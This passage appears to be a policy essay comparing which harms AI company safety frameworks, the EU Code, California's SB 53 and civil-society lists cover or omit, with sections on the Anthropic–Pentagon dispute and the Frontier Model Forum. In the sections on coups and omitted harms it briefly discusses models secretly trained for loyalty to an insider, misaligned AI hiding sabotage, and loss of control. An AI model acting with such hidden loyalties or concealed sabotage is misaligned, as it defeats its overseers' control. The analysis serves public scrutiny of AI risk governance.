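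The belief about risk may also come before the institutional purpose, as when somebody who concludes that AI might kill everyone starts an organisation to prevent it. Knowing why a group made a list isn't enough to judge whether the list is right. A fire brigade has an interest in drawing attention to fires, but its list of fire hazards may still be accurate. Domino and Weedon give readers a good reason to ask what each list leaves out, but readers still need evidence about the harms themselves.

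### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest list came from the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, which published ten principles for AI on 4 December 2026. They grew out of a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles hosted AI leaders including Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks with participants, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). The announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), mentions contributors from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

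The Dumfries House Principles are mostly values rather than harms. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, lists all ten. The first describes AI as "an essential engine of human progress", and the second calls prudence at the frontier "common sense". Others are that power should not be unaccountable, that humans must remain accountable "where stakes are ultimate", and that people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. ABC News reported that the document also refers to "potential existential risks".

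Two of these concerns, the environment and the fair sharing of burdens, are missing from the main company frameworks. The King has campaigned on the environment for decades, so its inclusion fits Domino and Weedon's argument. The principles contain no thresholds or tests. If a data centre raised electricity bills in a nearby town, the principles wouldn't determine whether that was an unfair burden or what the company should do about it.

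It isn't clear how far the companies have committed themselves. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse cites a BBC report that calls them signatories, but says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. In its announcement, Ditchley refers only to contributors and says the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation. The White House accord is also voluntary, but LaCasse reports that its signatories have now agreed to put all four of its layers of control in place by 31 January 2027.

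The King said the discussions had included "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Because the talks were confidential, the public can't tell what the disagreements were about or whether anyone proposed a harm that the others rejected. The drafters of the EU's code, by contrast, published each version, so rights groups could object before the text was final.

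## Which harms are left out, and the arguments for leaving them out

Most lists include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control, but they differ much more on other harms. The table compares the four main company frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and the civil-society lists, as of early December 2026. "Consider" again means signatories must ask whether the harm is a systemic risk. "Yes" under SB 53 means the law covers the harm only above its severity threshold.

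| Harm | Company frameworks | EU Code | SB 53 | Civil-society lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | All four | Mandatory | Yes | Red Lines |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Google DeepMind; research only at OpenAI and Meta | Mandatory | Yes | Red Lines |
| Cyberattacks | All but Anthropic | Mandatory | Yes, if the model acts largely alone | Red Lines |
| Loss of control | Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic (as sabotage); research only at OpenAI | Mandatory | Yes | Red Lines, Center for AI Safety |
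| Automated AI research | All four | Under loss of control | No | Red Lines |
| Manipulation of beliefs | Google DeepMind | Mandatory | No | Red Lines |
| Discrimination | None | Consider | No | Amnesty, EDRi |
| Suicides and psychological harm | None | Consider, as mental health | No | Red Lines, for manipulation of children |
| Non-consensual sexual images | None | Consider | No | Red Lines, for images of children |
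| State surveillance | None | Consider, as privacy | No | Red Lines, Amnesty, Access Now, EDRi |
| Military use | Research only at Meta (drones) | Purely military uses are outside the AI Act | Lawful federal use is exempt | Red Lines |
| Concentration of power | None directly | Consider | No | Center for AI Safety, AI Now |
| Slow loss of human influence | None | Consider, as harm to democracy | No | A third of the lists in the MIT repository mention loss of human agency |

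None of the four company frameworks has a threshold for any of the last six harms. OpenAI has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses its legal duties and also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) named none of the six among the risks listed when it announced that document in May.

Companies seldom explain these gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 above 10% for justifying what they leave out. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a harm but don't specify which one each missing harm fails to meet, so outsiders have to work it out.

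### Suicides and sexual images

A suicide that a chatbot encouraged would pass OpenAI's test for instantaneous or irremediable harms, because it is immediate and irreversible. Such deaths might also pass the severity test, because OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as severe and doesn't require them to happen in a single incident. California's law does require a single incident, so no number of separate suicides would be enough.

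In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone worse, and it may have helped some of them. But if chatbots drove one in 500 people in a group that size to suicide, 2,400 people would die.

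There is also evidence of less extreme harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites studies in which products designed to keep users engaged fostered psychological dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous actions. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people.

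These harms most clearly fail the test of measurability. OpenAI measures capabilities, but a chatbot doesn't need advanced capabilities to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates harms that arise because a model is good at something dangerous from harms that arise because it fails at something its developer wants. Company frameworks mostly test for dangerous skills, and OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being outside its framework.

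Non-consensual sexual images do not meet the severity criterion. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. At that rate, a country with 50 million adults would have 1.1 million victims, which would probably still fall short of OpenAI's severity threshold. Most apps that "undress" people in photographs explicitly target women. There is little systematic data on how often such images are made or how badly they hurt people, partly because victims are reluctant to report them.

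People were already making fake pornographic videos before 2021, the baseline for OpenAI's net-new test. Fake pornography could still meet that test, because free apps now let a schoolchild make it, which used to take some skill.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) handles harms it doesn't treat as catastrophic by referring readers to the company's Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind leaves such harms to Google's wider AI principles and safety practices. A company can change these rules or enforce them unevenly without having to reconsider whether its next model is safe to release.

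### Surveillance, war and seizures of power

Surveillance seldom kills anyone directly, so any severity test that counts only casualties and money leaves it out. Yet Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found governments using AI for surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, though that count is seven years old and includes lawful policing as well as repression. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that democracies also spy on their critics, citing the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland. Neither case depended on a frontier model, but a state that intercepts millions of messages needs someone to read them, and a frontier model could do that cheaply.

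Military use could easily meet a severity threshold. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli army, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants. Lavender, as the magazine described it, was a specialised program rather than a frontier model, but the report suggests the scale at which an army could use AI to select targets.

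A developer could argue that military use fails the net-new test, since armies can already kill thousands of people without AI. Military use may also fall outside the ways companies expect harm to happen. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for two of the main ones, a malicious user and a misaligned model, but a general lawfully ordering an air strike fits neither category. The law has gaps too, since California exempts lawful federal activity and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

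No AI-assisted coup is known to have happened, so the evidence consists of arguments about how one could. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the main one. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need their consent. Someone inside an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model might keep that loyalty after a government began to rely on it.

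A bloodless coup would fail OpenAI's severity test unless it did enormous economic damage. It would also be hard to fit under the measurability test, because no standard evaluation measures how much a model would help someone seize a country. It would probably pass the test for irreversible harm, since the new rulers could use the same AI systems to stay in power.

Anthropic comes closest to covering this danger. One reason it gives for its threshold on automated research is that fast progress could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. It recommends that all developers at that threshold stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal rules on how staff use models, but it does not firmly commit to doing so itself. Its own plans include using AI to search its development records for worrying behaviour by insiders.

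### Catastrophes without a single cause

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt event with one main cause, such as an extremely capable AI system that pursues the wrong goal and takes control of the resources it needs. An *accumulative* catastrophe begins with many smaller harms that weaken society over years, until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

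Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers have spread through household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout.

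Any list that considers harms one at a time can leave out harms that are dangerous in combination. Surveillance, unemployment and propaganda might each fall below a severity threshold even though together they make a collapse more likely. Kasirzadeh calls this "the risk fragmentation problem", in which separate rules for social harms and catastrophes leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed.

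One objection to the theory is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and computer simulations. But Kasirzadeh doesn't work out the thresholds at which the accumulated damage would become critical, so a company could not yet turn the theory into a rule about when to stop.

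*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that doesn't need a final shock. People currently influence the economy, culture and the state through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, and because these systems can't run without their work. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, even if it doesn't much care what they want.

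AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people would weaken workers' influence over employers and citizens' influence over the state. A strike has no force if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits depends much less on its citizens' support. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to faster competitors that don't. Those competitors can then spend their profits on lobbying and public persuasion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might at first grow richer while their share of economic power shrank, and might eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food.

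The economic evidence doesn't yet show this happening. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, found no effect of AI on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing. They also cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its answers without enough scrutiny. These effects are small compared with the loss of control over a civilisation, but the argument is about AI that can replace people in most jobs, so the figures for 2025 can't refute it.

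Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories leave out how people would react. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Many movements in history have resisted, redirected or reversed the use of a technology, and Jedlička expects AI to provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. Beliefs about AI could be enough to start such a conflict, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail by causing customers to withdraw their money.

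The criticism is fair, though a little overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that AI could make this harder by increasing the state's power over culture and behaviour. Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries. If Jedlička is right, a quiet drift into powerlessness is less likely than these theories suggest, but violent upheaval, which company frameworks also don't list, is more likely.

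Slow disempowerment would meet OpenAI's criterion for irreversible harm if Kulveit and colleagues are right that it is "effectively irreversible". It fails the measurability criterion, and it could also fail the severity criterion, because there might be no economic damage to count if the economy kept growing while people lost control of it.

### Why the same harms keep failing

California's single-incident rule excludes suicides and any other harm that kills people one at a time. The net-new test can exclude surveillance, war and sexual images because all three existed before frontier AI. A developer's decision to exclude them depends mostly on how seriously it takes changes in scale and cost. For example, if spying on 10 million people once took 50,000 analysts and now takes 20 people and a computer, far more governments can afford to do it.

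The demand for measurability counts against including suicides, coups and slow disempowerment, as well as harms that AI safety researchers have studied for years. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-copying AI because studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere could instead have put them on a research list like OpenAI's or Meta's.

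Many frameworks also assume that someone outside the company intends harm. Chin notes that the term "threat modelling" comes from cybersecurity and implies an attacker, although some dangers from AI have none. The method fits a biological attack well, since one malicious person uses a capable model to cause harm directly. In slow disempowerment, millions of people make reasonable choices, and the harm comes from how those choices interact. Chin treats gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states as catastrophic risks, alongside the more familiar risks of weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control.

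Exemptions for governments mean that the law leaves out much surveillance and military use of AI. Company policies have a similar gap because they assume that the attacker is an outsider, whereas a government that buys access to a model is a customer.

### The case for short lists

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers studied accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that an irreversible or global disaster would leave no chance to learn this way. A company that finds its chatbot encouraging self-harm can change it within days, while nobody can recall an engineered virus. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger proof before release that a model won't help someone make such a virus than that it won't encourage self-harm.

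Other rules also cover many of the harms that the frameworks leave out. Police can investigate people who make sexual images of their classmates, families can sue companies over a death, and data protection authorities can act against unlawful surveillance. Police, courts and regulators have legal powers and procedures that a company's safety team lacks. A framework that repeated their work could confuse people about who was responsible.

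A longer list would also leave less effort for each harm. Suppose a company has 40 people to evaluate dangerous capabilities. If it lists four harms, it can assign ten people to each, enough to design a careful study, but if it lists twenty, it has only two people for each and will probably rely on quick questionnaires. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". OpenAI gives a similar reason for setting a high bar for severity.

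Finally, a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. If a company promised to stop when its model "threatened democracy", it could always argue that this hadn't happened, while its critics could claim that every model qualified. Outsiders can check a narrower promise about help with known pathogens.

Bengio and colleagues made a comparable choice. Their 2025 report covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain that uncertainty is greatest there, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They don't dismiss the subjects they dropped, and the 2026 edition still covers sexual images, labour markets and human autonomy, which company frameworks mostly neglect.

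Leaving a subject to another body works only if that body takes it up. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance, but their report has no separate section on surveillance, military use or concentration of power, though India's technology minister describes concentration of power in a foreword as one of the challenges the report reviews.

### Which exclusions hold up

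Sexual images are the easiest exclusion to defend. Image generators that can make them are already common, so a threshold for that ability would reveal very little. Filters, training data without sexual content, criminal penalties and bans like the EU's are better remedies. However, people can remove the safeguards from models they download, so the law also has to cover those who build and sell apps that make these images. Leaving these images out of a framework doesn't excuse a developer that releases an image generator without adequate filters.

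Whether to leave out suicides linked to chatbots is harder to decide. A company can correct a chatbot quickly, which is a good reason to handle these deaths through a separate process. But the argument that the risk can't be measured is weak, because a developer can test how often a model responds dangerously in long conversations with simulated users in distress. OpenAI could set a maximum rate and refuse to release a model that exceeded it. A threshold for total deaths per year would also suit suicides better than California's rule, which counts deaths from a single incident.

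The argument that other laws already apply is weakest for state surveillance, because a government that wants to watch its citizens can often change the law or exempt itself. Testing a model's capabilities wouldn't help much, since surveillance can use ordinary skills such as summarising messages. The risk depends on which governments get access and what they may do with it. A developer could treat abuse by a government customer as a threat model, publish its conditions for sales to governments and explain any change to them. Having a usage policy isn't a sufficient reason to leave state surveillance out of the framework, particularly if the developer can grant exceptions in private.

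A reasonable argument for leaving out military use is that elected governments should decide whether to go to war, and a company shouldn't overrule them. That justifies leaving out the question of whether a war is right, but not ignoring a model that confuses civilians with soldiers, which is a technical failure that developers can test for and that could kill thousands of people. A company can also set its own conditions for military customers.

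The exclusion of coups is the hardest to defend. A coup can be sudden and irreversible, and courts may be unable to punish the people who carried it out. Companies give the same reasons for including biological weapons. Coup risk is difficult to measure, but Anthropic already covers sabotage by misaligned AI, which is similarly difficult to measure because the model may hide what it is doing. Evaluators could look for secret loyalties in a model, and auditors could check whether any one executive can remove its safeguards. At the very least, companies could list coups as a research topic.

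A framework can reasonably omit a threshold for the slow loss of human influence for now, because nobody knows which measurement should stop a release, or at what level. But it should still include research on the problem, because the damage might be permanent by the time it became obvious. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how far that loss has gone, and Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators do. No single company could measure most of this, but each developer could publish how often its customers let a model make important decisions without human review, which outsiders can't easily count.

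## Whose interests the choices serve

Company frameworks and the American and British security lists cover similar harms and leave out similar ones, above all state surveillance, military use and seizures of power. This may be because companies and governments are protecting themselves, because the people who wrote the lists learned from the same experts and funders, or because the listed harms are the gravest ones that nobody else handles.

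| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial and state interest | Lists leave out harms that come from ordinary products or from governments | A company accepts large costs because of a harm, or gives up a government customer over one |
| Shared background | People in the same network write similar lists, even if they have nothing to sell, and outsiders write different ones | People with other training and other funders arrive at the same list |
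| Merit | Listed harms are worse than omitted ones, and no other body deals with them | A missing harm is as grave and as neglected as the listed ones |

All three could be partly true, so the most useful cases are those where they predict different things.

### The argument from self-interest

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made this argument most fully for military AI. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that a focus on hypothetical CBRN weapons had crowded out discussion of how armies already use AI, including for surveillance and choosing targets. They also warned that personal data in commercial models could help an adversary find and target people. Removing that data would affect a company's whole product, whereas filtering questions about nerve agents affects few customers.

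Khlaaf and Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and safety organisations had taken over decisions the public should make about how much risk to human life is acceptable, and had replaced established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones.

The omitted harms fit the argument that these choices serve companies and governments. Employers buy software that discriminates, and some suicides linked to chatbots involve products that companies design to keep people talking. Governments buy surveillance and military AI. State interest also explains why California exempts lawful federal activity and why China's rules protect the Communist Party.

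Self-interest is a weaker explanation for which harms are on the lists. Fear of biological weapons helps developers that keep their model weights private, because it is an argument against making weights public. But Meta also listed biological weapons in February 2025, when its strategy was to give its models away. Google's AI division added harmful manipulation to its list, even though Google earns most of its money from advertising.

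Biological safeguards also cost money. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma et al. (2025) tested filters that block dangerous scientific requests. The filters raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A company spending $1 billion a year to run its models would have paid another $237 million, although Anthropic has since built much cheaper versions.

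These costs show that frameworks are not only publicity, but companies may still be using them to protect themselves from ruin. A developer whose model helped start an epidemic might not survive the lawsuits, so on biological weapons the company and the public want much the same thing. Their interests diverge when the victims aren't customers and can't easily sue, like a job applicant who never learns why a model rejected her.

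### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models without limits is the best evidence against a simple self-interest account. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its contracts for Claude had a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

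That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written for, and that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without people in control.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that might expose the government to sabotage or spying. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models. He pointed out that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth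 barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

Two courts have since ruled on two separate designations:

- On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it a fair chance to respond, and violated the procurement law behind one designation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.
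- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under that law or the Constitution. One of the three judges dissented.

Anthropic therefore remains blacklisted under the 2018 law, despite winning in California. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

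A company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed. Anthropic may have expected to gain in reputation, but it risked far more than the $200 million agreement over two harms that a government customer would cause. Companies acting only out of self-interest would be expected to avoid this kind of fight.

But Anthropic addressed these harms through a contract, not its Responsible Scaling Policy. The surveillance clause protected only Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits as "purely contractual", because Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The contract did not require Anthropic to test its models or report the results, as a threshold in the safety framework would have. The company had also already given up most of its other restrictions in private negotiations.

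The dispute also gives other developers a reason to keep these harms off their lists. A company that publicly promises never to supply AI for mass surveillance can't quietly drop the promise when a government objects, and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows how easily it could lose the contract. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic's refusal is evidence that it wasn't acting out of self-interest, but the government's response makes it more plausible that self-interest will determine what the industry does next.

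### The Frontier Model Forum

Shared background could explain why the lists are similar, even if no company was protecting a product. The most obvious possible source is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of work on safety, and intend to contribute.

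According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the group had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Only member companies have board seats, one each, and most of the six directors work on policy or government affairs. The Forum runs working groups on biology, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. In March 2025 its members also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, giving CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy as examples.

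The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) finds an emerging consensus on three subjects: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and "advanced autonomous behavior", which includes AI that acts against human intentions or rapidly improves itself. Every member's framework covered at least two of them. The Forum describes the taxonomy as a survey of existing practice, and the dates support this, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Forum gave any advice on what a framework should contain.

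In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommended that companies cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and found no broad consensus on other subjects, including autonomous AI. The brief may have made Meta more comfortable leaving loss of control out of the framework it published three months later. It evidently didn't bind the Forum's members, because Amazon and Microsoft published frameworks the same month as Meta and both included a form of autonomous AI.

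Biological weapons allow a closer comparison of wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) set out its members' thresholds as of May 2025 and found "slight variations" on one idea, help for people with limited scientific expertise:

| Company | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert | "Material uplift" | Other public research or tools |
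| Anthropic | People with basic science or engineering training | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist" | None stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | None stated |
| Microsoft, top level | A "low-skilled actor" | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | None stated |
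| OpenAI | "Novices" with basic technical training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 |

The companies share an idea but word it differently, and if they had copied a template, they would probably have used the same baseline. The dollar figures also differ, since the Forum's taxonomy gives tens of billions as an example of catastrophic damage, while OpenAI requires hundreds of billions. The idea is older than the Forum's guidance, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already referred to non-experts making such weapons. The clearest documented case of borrowing is between two Forum members, OpenAI and Meta.

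The published documents suggest that the Forum mostly tidied up and spread ideas its members already had. It could still have shaped the frameworks through meetings that left no public record. Its biology group met every two months with experts from inside and outside the companies.

### Shared funders and shared assumptions

The Forum probably has more influence over what researchers can measure. Its founding members and several philanthropists contributed to the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages. In its first round of research grants, the fund gave $4 million to twelve recipients for work on biological evaluations, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive AI. In the second, it gave more than $5.2 million to eleven recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

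One grant helped the nonprofit SecureBio build a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, which companies can now run on their models. Funding for such work helps biological weapons meet OpenAI's condition that a risk be measurable, and harms can keep failing that condition if no one funds similar work on them. The grants for synthetic content are an exception, but no title in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to July 2026, is about discrimination, surveillance, military use or political manipulation.

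Some people and organizations also have more than one role in this field. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, contributed to the AI Safety Fund, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large investment round. Bengio worked on both the International AI Safety Report and the EU's Code. METR, which introduced the idea of frameworks, now reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

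In a 2013 chapter on the financial crisis, law professor James Kwak described how regulators' ties to an industry can influence them without any bribery. He used the term "cultural capture" for what happens when regulators come to share an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire their status or move in the same circles. An official who has spent years discussing engineered viruses with company scientists may sincerely regard these viruses as the obvious danger and a welfare algorithm as outside their job.

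Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made a related criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that a technical approach alone can't make AI safe, because harm also depends on the institutions that use AI and on who has power over whom.

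Civil-society groups have no models to sell, so their lists are a good test of whether self-interest explains which harms are chosen. The Center for AI Safety works closely with AI researchers, and its list overlaps heavily with the companies' lists. Amnesty and Coding Rights start from investigations of government systems, and their lists are very different. Self-interest alone wouldn't predict this difference between charities, but shared background does.

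This explanation has more trouble accounting for what the companies omit. The Center for AI Safety warns about concentration of power, and researchers in the same field wrote the main study of AI-enabled coups. The companies regularly consult people who know about these dangers, so ignorance can't explain the omissions. China's framework also fits this explanation poorly. Its drafters answer to a different government in a very different political system, yet they included CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They may have read the same research, but their agreement is some evidence that these three dangers are serious in themselves.

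### Are these simply the gravest harms?

Developers would say that merit explains most of the overlap. The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments around the world generally recognise the risks in frameworks, and that some are already subject to international law, while culture may affect how people see other AI harms. It adds that companies can amend their lists as they learn more. It also accepts that developers shouldn't have the final word on how much risk is acceptable, and says that deciding this "requires inclusive public discourse".

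International agreement only partly justifies singling out biological and chemical weapons. Treaties ban them, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, also prohibits discrimination and arbitrary interference with privacy. The existence of treaties also conflicts with the claim that frameworks cover what no other body handles, since health agencies, police forces and arms inspectors all work on chemical or biological threats.

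A better defense of the choices on their merits is that some dangers depend on what a model can do, and its developer is best placed to find that out before release. A health agency can prepare for an epidemic, but it can't easily discover that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a virus. This justifies listing biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also gives companies a defensible reason to put less effort into nuclear weapons, since the main obstacle to building them is getting the fissile material.

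The same argument also applies to harms that the companies leave out. A developer is also best placed to find out whether someone has trained a model to be secretly loyal to them. When Amodei defended Anthropic's two limits in an email to the Pentagon in January 2026, he based them on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Safety frameworks exist to turn such knowledge into rules. If Anthropic knew enough about Claude's reliability to risk billions of dollars over autonomous weapons, it knew enough to set a threshold for them, or at least list them as a research topic.

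Merit therefore explains the core of the lists well, and shared background helps explain why companies describe and test those dangers so similarly. Self-interest best explains the treatment of government customers, which the other two don't account for, although Anthropic's dispute shows that a company can act against its commercial interest.

### Access, influence and motive

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that to show an industry has captured regulation, a critic has to establish what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Critics often apply a looser standard, treating a meeting between officials and a company as proof that the company got what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss's standard applies to laws and codes, but not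 to a company's own framework, which the company was always free to write as it liked.

There is plenty of evidence that developers had access to people working on the rules. Developers had separate workshops with the drafters of the EU's Code, and people who studied California's law later went to work for companies that must obey it. The workshops or the job moves could have affected which harms the rules cover, but this evidence doesn't show that they did.

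Evidence of influence must trace a change to whoever sought it. California's legislative record does so by linking several exemptions to opponents' objections, as does the White House's written instruction to NIST to remove references to misinformation. The evidence is weaker for the removal of discrimination from the EU Code's mandatory list, because no document traces it to lobbying.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about companies' influence on policy. Fifteen described companies shaping the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and seven thought officials deferred to the industry because of its status. Control over the agenda is particularly relevant to lists of harms, because nobody has to lobby against including a harm that never comes up. The interviews show what experts believe, but they don't establish what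 happened in any particular decision.

Motive is the hardest to prove. The California court could make a finding about the Pentagon's motive for punishing Anthropic because the Pentagon had put its reasons in writing, including a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No comparable document shows why any developer left surveillance or coups out of its framework.

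A plan for a new industry body illustrates how hard it is to infer motive from an outcome. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. They modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

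Three competitors would set the standards for testing their own models, and a harm that those standards left out could go untested at all three. Critics including Bill Gates have warned that self-regulation is not enough for AI. The arrangement may not be an attempt to keep regulators out, though it looks like one. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

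## Ways to make the choice open to challenge

Critics can seldom prove why a developer left a harm off its list. They wouldn't have to if they could challenge the omission itself, whatever the motive. That would take four things:

1. **Reasons.** The body that makes the list publishes its reasons for leaving a harm out, in enough detail for someone to dispute them.
2. **A right to object.** People outside that body can object, including people who have no contract with the developer.
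3. **An answer by a deadline.** The body has to respond to the arguments within a fixed time.
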